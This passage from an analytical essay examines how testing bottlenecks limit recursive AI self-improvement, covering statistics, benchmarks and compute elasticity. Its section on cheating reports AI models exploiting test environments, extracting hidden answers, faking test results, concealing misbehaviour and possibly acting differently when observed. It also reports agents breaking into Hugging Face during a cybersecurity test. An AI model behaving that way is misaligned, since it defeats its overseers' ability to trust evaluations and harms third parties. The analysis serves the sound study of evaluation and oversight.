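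Zheng and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to pick the best of several programs, which allows a small check on this assumption. Its success rates with two, three, four and five programs were 61%, 43%, 35% and 31%. These correspond to *β* values of 0.23, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.14, so *β* fell at first and then levelled off. These lists are far too short to show what would happen with one good candidate in a thousand. If a weak designer's *β* falls towards zero in a list that long and a strong designer's does not, the strong designer's advantage could be much greater than nine.

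### Fast tests and slow tests

Luuk also simulated whole searches. Each search in the table below had 100 candidates that might be improvements and 900 that were certain to be useless. Some could be tested only after the designer had confirmed others, as some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The table gives the average time to find every improvement within reach:

| Designer | *β* | Each test takes 1 unit | Each test takes 100 units |
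|---|---|---|---|
| Almost random | 0.0009 | 814 | 80,626 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 90 | 8,753 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect chooser ran about nine tests in both cases, so the difference between 9.4 and 902 comes almost entirely from how long each test took. In the slow case, the candidates' effects also depended more on one another. An almost random searcher with fast tests finished before the perfect chooser with slow tests.

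A few slow tests among many fast ones can greatly reduce a strong designer's advantage. In another version of the fast search, ten important candidates took 20 times as long to test. The weak designer's time rose from 90 units to 146 and the strong designer's rose from 10.5 to 51.5, so the strong designer went from being 8.6 times as fast to 2.8 times as fast. Luuk meant the slow tests to represent waiting for someone's permission, but the arithmetic would be the same if a few steps in a series of AI improvements needed long training runs.

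The model leaves out several ways a clever designer could do better. Because it fixes the time per test, it excludes the most important one, inventing a faster test, which may be intelligence's largest contribution. Luuk replies that somebody would have to test the new method too, but he accepts that it could make later tests much faster. In neural architecture search, early stopping and shared weights reduced the compute per test far more than any proposer in those experiments improved the hit rate.

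Each test in the model also shows only whether one candidate helps. Luuk argues that more informative tests would add little, because a perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But that chooser still uses one test for each of about nine improvements. A designer that combined all nine in one system might need only one test, provided the changes worked well together and the test would show which one caused the problem if they didn't.

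Designers in the model also don't get better at choosing as results come in. A confirmed candidate can make new ones available, but *β* stays the same. Wen and colleagues' training on 6,000 past comparisons shows how much old results can improve later choices. The model also excludes discovery by reasoning alone, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks could let a superintelligence learn a lot from little evidence.

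A designer with *β* = 0.9 could reasonably skip many tests, but only if it had good reason to believe its *β* was that high. The obvious way to find out is to check its past predictions against real results.

### Unfamiliar designs

A predictor's past accuracy is a reason to trust it only on candidates similar to those it was tested on. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 77% of pairs from published papers and 64% of unpublished ones, though the second sample is too small to show that the drop is real. ForeAgent did well in two competitions outside the earlier set of comparisons, which is encouraging, but its programs still combined familiar machine learning methods. None of these experiments tested predictions about a design as different from its predecessors as the transformer was from the LSTM.

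Past results could be seriously misleading in a case like that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the transformer's advantage appears in large training runs, so a predictor trained only on results from small networks would have had little evidence of it. Its prediction might still be correct if it accounted for why the advantage grows with scale. Otherwise, the predictor would need results from larger runs, which somebody would have to carry out.

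A predictor also becomes less reliable when a designer uses it to select ideas. A designer that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those with the highest predictions will collect ideas that the predictor overrates, just as a genetic algorithm finds the false optima of a surrogate model. Within the 26 competitions, DeepSeek was right more often when it was more confident, so a designer could focus its tests on the uncertain cases. But a predictor can be confident and wrong about a new kind of design, so the designer should also test some candidates with high-confidence predictions.

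These checks need only about 40 fresh comparisons to reliably detect a drop in a predictor's accuracy from 77% to 60%. If each program runs for an hour, a few machines can finish the comparisons in a day or two. For the largest language models, 40 separate comparisons would take up to 80 training runs of several months each.

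## 2025 and 2026: why testing gets harder as AI systems improve

Forty comparisons can reveal a 17-point drop in accuracy, but many improvements to AI systems are much smaller. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. If all 82 had sped up training by the same percentage, each would have made it only 4.4% faster.

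METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had six AI models try to beat the speedrun's March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. A designer that can't tell gains this small from noise will discard real improvements and build on false ones.

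The formula for time per improvement assumes that a test takes a fixed time and gives the right answer. Both assumptions become less accurate as AI systems improve.

### How many trials a small gain needs

Suppose the current system succeeds on 50% of tasks and a candidate succeeds on 51%. Researchers usually want a comparison to meet two standards. If the systems are equally good, it should report a difference only 5% of the time. If the candidate really is better, it should detect this 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials follows in five steps:

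1. A single trial with a 50% chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. The average of *n* independent trials has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.707/√*n*.
3. At the 5% level, an observed difference counts only if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations.
4. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it, or 2.80 in all.
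5. So 0.01 = 2.80 × 0.707/√*n*, which gives about 39,000 trials for each system.

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of trials:

| Candidate's success rate | Trials per system |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 50.5% | 157,000 |

If each trial takes an hour, detecting the one-point gain takes nine years on one machine, or just over three days on 1,000 machines.

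Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce this a lot. Score each task +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the current system does, and 0 if their results match. The average score is the gain, *d*. If the results differ on a share *s* of the tasks, the variance of a score is *s* − *d*², so

> tasks needed ≈ 2.80² × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*²

Two unrelated systems that each succeed half the time get different results on half of the tasks, and the formula again gives 39,000. Similar systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If two systems share this pattern and their results on the mixed third are like independent coin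 tosses, they differ on only a sixth of the tasks.

| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect a one-point gain |
|---|---|
| One half | 39,200 |
| One sixth | 13,000 |
| One in ten | 7,800 |
| One in fifty | 1,600 |

The saving is largest for small changes to an existing system. A very different design may succeed and fail on different tasks than the existing system does, though its gain might also be large enough to detect easily.

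All these trials measure particular trained systems. If the candidate is a new training method, more trials of one network can't show how much results vary between training runs, so the designer has to train several networks with each method.

### Tasks long enough to be hard

Two systems that solve every task in a test get the same score, however much they differ. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their systems improve, and harder tasks usually take longer.

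*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. To find a task's length, METR hires skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. If a system succeeds on 75% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI system may finish them much faster than a person.

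Fitting the curve requires tasks that the system fails. If the system solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and its estimated position depends on a handful of results. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval for that estimate as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

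The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't affect the trend.

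For the same reason, a comparison of two models is more reliable than an estimate of either model's horizon, but METR (2026) says the error bars for comparisons are only a bit smaller. METR considers it pointless to care whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A designer who wants to detect gains that small needs a different test.

METR updated its measure in November 2026 with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, but both figures are third-hand,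 cited from a report in The Information.

Extending the measure to longer tasks is expensive. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours requires 3,600 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for people working on the speedrun, that costs $540,000. If horizons double about every four months, doubling the length of the tasks keeps the suite useful for only about four more months.

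A developer choosing between two AI systems can avoid this cost, because it doesn't need to know how long a person would take. But it still needs tasks that the systems sometimes fail, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough time for the systems to work. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At five times human speed, a 40-hour task takes eight hours. If task lengths double every four months, the systems' speed must double just as often to keep that wait from growing.

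Checking can take longer than the trials themselves. METR could in theory finish the roughly 1,000 runs for one model in about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

### Systems that cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how one counts such attempts:

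| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with abilities it may not have. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models based on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. This seems reasonable, but a trend can't show whether a particular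 model has departed from it, so the conclusion depends heavily on the other scores.

Cheating does more damage when a designer uses the scores to choose among many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 20 cheats, and those that cheat always outscore the honest ones. A designer who keeps the top scorer from a batch of 50 then has a 92% chance of keeping one that cheated. One version of the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine faked the results of tests it hadn't run.

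METR believes the instructions it gives a model can affect how often the model cheats. Developers can fix the faults they find in a test and reword its instructions, but they may then have to run older systems on the changed test to make a fair comparison.

### Errors that matter more near the top

A test can give the wrong score even when a system does not cheat. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects and checks solutions automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a system that solved all 500 correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability.

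Errors like these matter little while systems are weak. A system that solves half of the problems fails 250, and the 82 flawed checks cause at most a third of those failures. If a system can solve every problem, the flawed checks may cause all of its failures. Any remaining differences between very good systems may then depend on which one happens to write code that the flawed checks accept.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored it at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works with.

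The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with software that suits it. A designer needs both kinds of score, because an unusual candidate may perform below its ability in a standard harness, but giving each candidate a special harness makes it unclear whether the model or the harness caused a gain. Finding a suitable harness also requires testing, which METR does on a small separate set of tasks before every full evaluation.

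### Testing for safety

A more capable successor also has to be safe enough to use, and high scores on difficult tasks don't show that it is. Testing safety can take many more trials than testing ability, because even rare failures may do serious damage. If a system fails in a particular way with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they need about three million.

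This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in normal use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, in which case more trials of the same kind don't help. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and reported that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could be safer or just better at avoiding detection. It thinks traditional tests before release cannot establish which is true, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

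Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers have to contain and monitor the AI systems they test, which adds to the cost of testing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after the Hugging Face incident. The growth came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who moved from other work. The figure covers much more than testing, so it is only a rough measure of the growth in testing effort.

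80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that faster cycles of improvement leave less time to verify that each model is safe before it helps build the next. Suppose a cycle consists of five months of development and one month of safety testing. If development becomes five times as fast but testing still takes a month, testing grows from a sixth of the cycle to half.

### AI systems that write, run and check tests

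Better AI systems can do more of the testing work themselves, so the cost of testing need not rise with the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents give some evidence of how much they could do by October 2026. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The following table combines success rates from OpenAI with two that appear in a Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

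| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |

The agents were therefore much better at watching an experiment than at building the environment for one. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. But researchers can now build and try some experimental tools in one day instead of several.

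Designing a good test seems harder. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that has no automatic check. This evidence covers only the models of late 2026, and OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which is a reason to doubt that these weaknesses will last long.

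AI systems already help to check results. METR looks for cheating by hand and also uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cases, and several people then review the flagged runs. Mathematics and the speedrun are easier to check, because even a result that was very hard to produce can be checked with a proof checker or a timer. Other work needs more judgement. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using only automatic checks.

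An AI checker can also make errors that more trials won't remove. Suppose a candidate and the current system both fail half the time, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of the candidate's failures but none of the current system's. The candidate then appears to be one percentage point better. With 39,000 trials per system, the designer has an 80% chance of mistaking this false gain for a real one. To discover the error, somebody has to compare a sample of the checker's decisions with more reliable ones. That takes at least a few hundred of the candidate's failures, because a random sample of 150 has about a 5% chance of including none that the checker wrongly accepted.

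## 2025 and 2026: what testing does to the speed of an intelligence explosion

A leading AI company uses most of its research computing power for work other than the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. A later Epoch AI article estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for about $500 million of this, or roughly 10%. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, artificial training data and other work.

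These figures are rough because they rest on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, before the year had ended, and on guesses about the training runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the total, so OpenAI almost certainly used most of the compute for other work. Nobody outside the company knows how much of it was used to run candidate designs.

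The supply of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and that it has committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025. But new chips and data centres take time to build, so the dispute is mostly about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that the hardware hardly changes in the meantime. The question is how much faster a company would progress if it suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips.

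### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If a company that wants the cheapest mix responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it can't change the mix, the elasticity is zero.

A standard formula for research output is

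> output = (*w* × *K*ᵖ + (1 − *w*) × *L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ
>
> where *p* = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *w* is the weight on compute. Both inputs and the output start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, *p* is −1 and the formula becomes

> output = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

If compute stays fixed, twice as much thinking raises output to 1.33, ten times as much raises it to 1.82, and unlimited thinking raises it to 2.

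This is another form of the formula for time per improvement. With a weight of 80% on compute, the ceiling is 1.25, as in the ten-day cycle. An elasticity of zero corresponds to the team that already designs its next batch while the current tests run. A much larger gain is possible only if the extra thinking changes which tests the team runs.

### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A larger shift towards compute in response would mean that compute is better at replacing researchers.

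The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to pay, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. If the estimate is right, plentiful thinking by AI systems could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

The second calculation counted experiments instead of raw compute, because a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at close to full size. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. If the elasticity is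 zero, no amount of extra thinking would help without more large experiments.

In their model, the elasticity largely decides whether an explosion can happen. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms and *R* its research effort. Then

> speed of improvement = constant × *A*ᵃ × *R*ᵇ

The exponent *a* depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and *b* is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress feeds on itself without limit if the total exponent on *A* exceeds 1. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.6:

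| Elasticity | Total exponent on *A* | Result with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Explosion |
| Exactly 1, equal weights | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 | Growth slows down |
| Below 1 | 0.6 | Growth slows down sooner |

In the last row, the fixed compute limits research effort, so adding AI researchers eventually stops helping. An explosion would then require *a* itself to exceed 1. If it did, human researchers alone would already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

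The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so the calculation assumes that it always equalled a third of their training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that everything outside the final training runs used nine times as much compute as those runs, though that includes more than research. The elasticity would be the same with any constant ratio, but not with one that changed over time.

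Whitfill and Wu note that the first calculation uses better data. But they also note that if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

The two calculations differ in whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. This one-time gain doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments still can't keep growing. But if better designers could keep learning from smaller and smaller runs, the number of useful experiments would rise without new hardware.

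### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answers the bottleneck objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought, a research organisation, describes as a rough research note. The objection borrows elasticities from the rest of the economy, such as an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these speeds, relative to the present:

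| Elasticity | 1,000 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a bottleneck would barely show at first but could become severe later. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the speeds of research predicted by the top and bottom of his range differ by a factor of three, and with a million times as much, by a factor of about 40.

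He has several reasons for expecting a higher elasticity than in manufacturing. The economic studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold increase is an enormous extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, while an intelligence explosion would supply smarter and faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every employee were as good as the company's best. Elasticities also tend to be higher in the long run, because people eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become cheap, and AI systems that think very fast might do this in days.

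These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but most of them give weaker support for any particular higher number. Davidson also argues that the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers couldn't speed up progress at least tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of software. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

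The ceilings also depend on the weights, which Davidson sets equal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds and the weights match these shares, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

His most interesting reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If only experiments close to full size count, as a sceptic would argue, then the supply has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Yet Forethought sees no sign that progress slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero if full-size experiments are the input. It doesn't show that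 small experiments would have been enough on their own, since every new generation of larger models was also a test at a size that nobody had tried before.

Davidson adds that progress needs only one route that a shortage of compute doesn't block. Developers might, for example, improve the software around a model or have the model produce better training data. He also notes that AI systems could, in principle, replace an experiment by working through a network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. He offers this only as a toy example, and it would take far more compute than running the experiment.

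Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson later wrote that their assumption of an elasticity of 1 was probably a bit too high. In the same note, he gave a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At recent rates, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripling, such an increase takes four to five years.

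Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use a lower threshold and give higher odds. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. All these odds are judgements informed by models, and the elasticity remains one of the models' least certain inputs.

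### Why friction might grow

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI systems to help build their successors without setting off a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert argues that agents are already good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed set of text, but that a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together and watch many measures at once. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. An agent maximising one score wouldn't detect such damage.

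Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running agents in parallel, since copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Suppose each agent proposes one idea, picked at random from the same 50. On average, ten agents would produce about nine different ideas and 100 agents about 43. A thousand agents would almost certainly produce all 50, along with 950 duplicates. Human supervision is another limit. Many researchers can direct three or four agents and some can direct 30 or 40, but he doubts that many could come up with 300 tasks a day.

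Finally, people decide who gets the chips, which Lambert regards as a minor obstacle by comparison. He thinks companies will let AI systems optimise small parts of the process, at a cost of less than $1 million a day, long before they hand over billions of dollars of compute.

Lambert argues from experience and doesn't measure these losses. The limit on supervision might disappear if AI systems became good at directing one another, although he expects them to run into the same problem. Duplicate ideas and narrow scores are more lasting problems, because adding more agents of the same kind doesn't fix them.

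### How short a generation can get

Each round of improvement would take time even without these frictions. Economists often model an intelligence explosion with an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to capability raised to some power. If that power is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. In such a model, each tiny improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. Ord asks what happens when each round has to finish before its gains can contribute to the next.

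He shows that capability can then grow without limit before a finite date only if both of these are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

The proof has two cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the generation times have a finite sum, infinitely many generations finish within that time, and the gains pass every level before it ends.

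Generations that keep getting shorter don't necessarily meet the first condition. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second 1/2 of a year, the third 1/3, and so on. The process completes about 12,000 generations in its first ten years and keeps getting faster, but capability never becomes infinite in finite time, however much each generation gains. If the times are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months, and capability would become infinite in that time even if each generation added only one point.

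Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the process reaches infinity at year four. The result is very different if no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year:

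| Doubling | Finished, with no floor | Finished, with a floor of 0.25 years | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Year 2 | Year 2 | 2 times |
| 2nd | Year 3 | Year 3 | 4 times |
| 3rd | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 | 8 times |
| 4th | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 | 16 times |
| 5th | Year 3.875 | Year 4 | 32 times |
| 10th | Year 3.996 | Year 5.25 | 1,024 times |

With the floor, computers are 32 times as fast at year four instead of infinitely fast. The two processes are identical until year 3.75, so nobody could tell from the results up to then which one was under way.

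A test with a minimum duration creates a floor of this kind, no matter how fast the designer thinks. The designer could remove the floor only by trusting untested designs or by finding tests that keep getting shorter.

But a minimum time per generation doesn't make progress slow. If each generation takes two months and doubles capability, capability grows 64-fold in a year and about 4,000-fold in two. If each generation adds only 10%, capability grows 77% a year. The size of the gain therefore matters a great deal to people living through the process, even though it can't produce infinite growth by itself.

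Ord considers one sequence of events quite plausible. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. AI systems then take over more of the work and shorten the generation time, so the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again at a much faster rate, and it levels off only when the system runs out of possible improvements.

The choice of measure can also make an explosion look more dramatic than it is. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, this time goes to infinity, but the share of tasks done correctly has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon behaves similarly, except that long horizons are hard to measure in practice.

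### What one cycle passes on to the next

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares self-improvement to an epidemic, in which everything depends on how many people each patient infects. The corresponding number for AI research is

> reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share that survives / added difficulty

Suppose a small advance could make research 30% more productive, 60% of this benefit remains after development, and the advance makes the next one 15% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.15, or 1.2. The effect of an advance grows from one cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

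Testing lowers the reproduction number and lengthens each cycle. Proposals that fail their tests, or wait too long to be tested, reduce the share of the benefit that survives. If only 40% survived in the example, the reproduction number would be 0.8 and the effect would die out. Longer cycles slow growth because an advance's effect can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle, however productive the research becomes. At 1.2 per cycle, the effect can grow by at most 44% in a year of six-month cycles, but can nearly triple in a year of two-month cycles.

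Burtsev concludes that fast progress is poor evidence of an explosion. A company that doubles its compute and staff may progress much faster without changing the reproduction number, and a process whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look ordinary for a while. A research field's number can be above 1 even when every company's number is below 1, because companies copy one another's improvements.

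### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for the present. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up when human staff, compute and every other outside input stay constant. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a return of 1.
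2. *The effect of efficiency on capability.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The number here is 6.5, meaning that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. *The effect of capability on research.* This is the increase in research effort from each extra point, and nobody has measured it properly.

The third number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the older model was roughly useless for engineering. For the newer period, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A roughly tenfold gain would have been needed to reach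 it.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely to be too high. It also measures a gain in people's work, and research needs compute too. If work and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and compute stays fixed, four times as much work produces only 1.6 times as much research. The estimate then falls from 9% per point to about 3%.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates, and if research inputs still triple each year, they lead to these thresholds:

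| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, main training only) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, main training only) | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, another estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold drops below 9% and the conclusion reverses. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and there are signs of that too. So the calculation is only weak evidence that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet. The paper says the effect of each extra point is probably rising, and it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

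Much of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures:

| Measure | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI, as Anthropic's staff estimated it | Anthropic | About 4 times |
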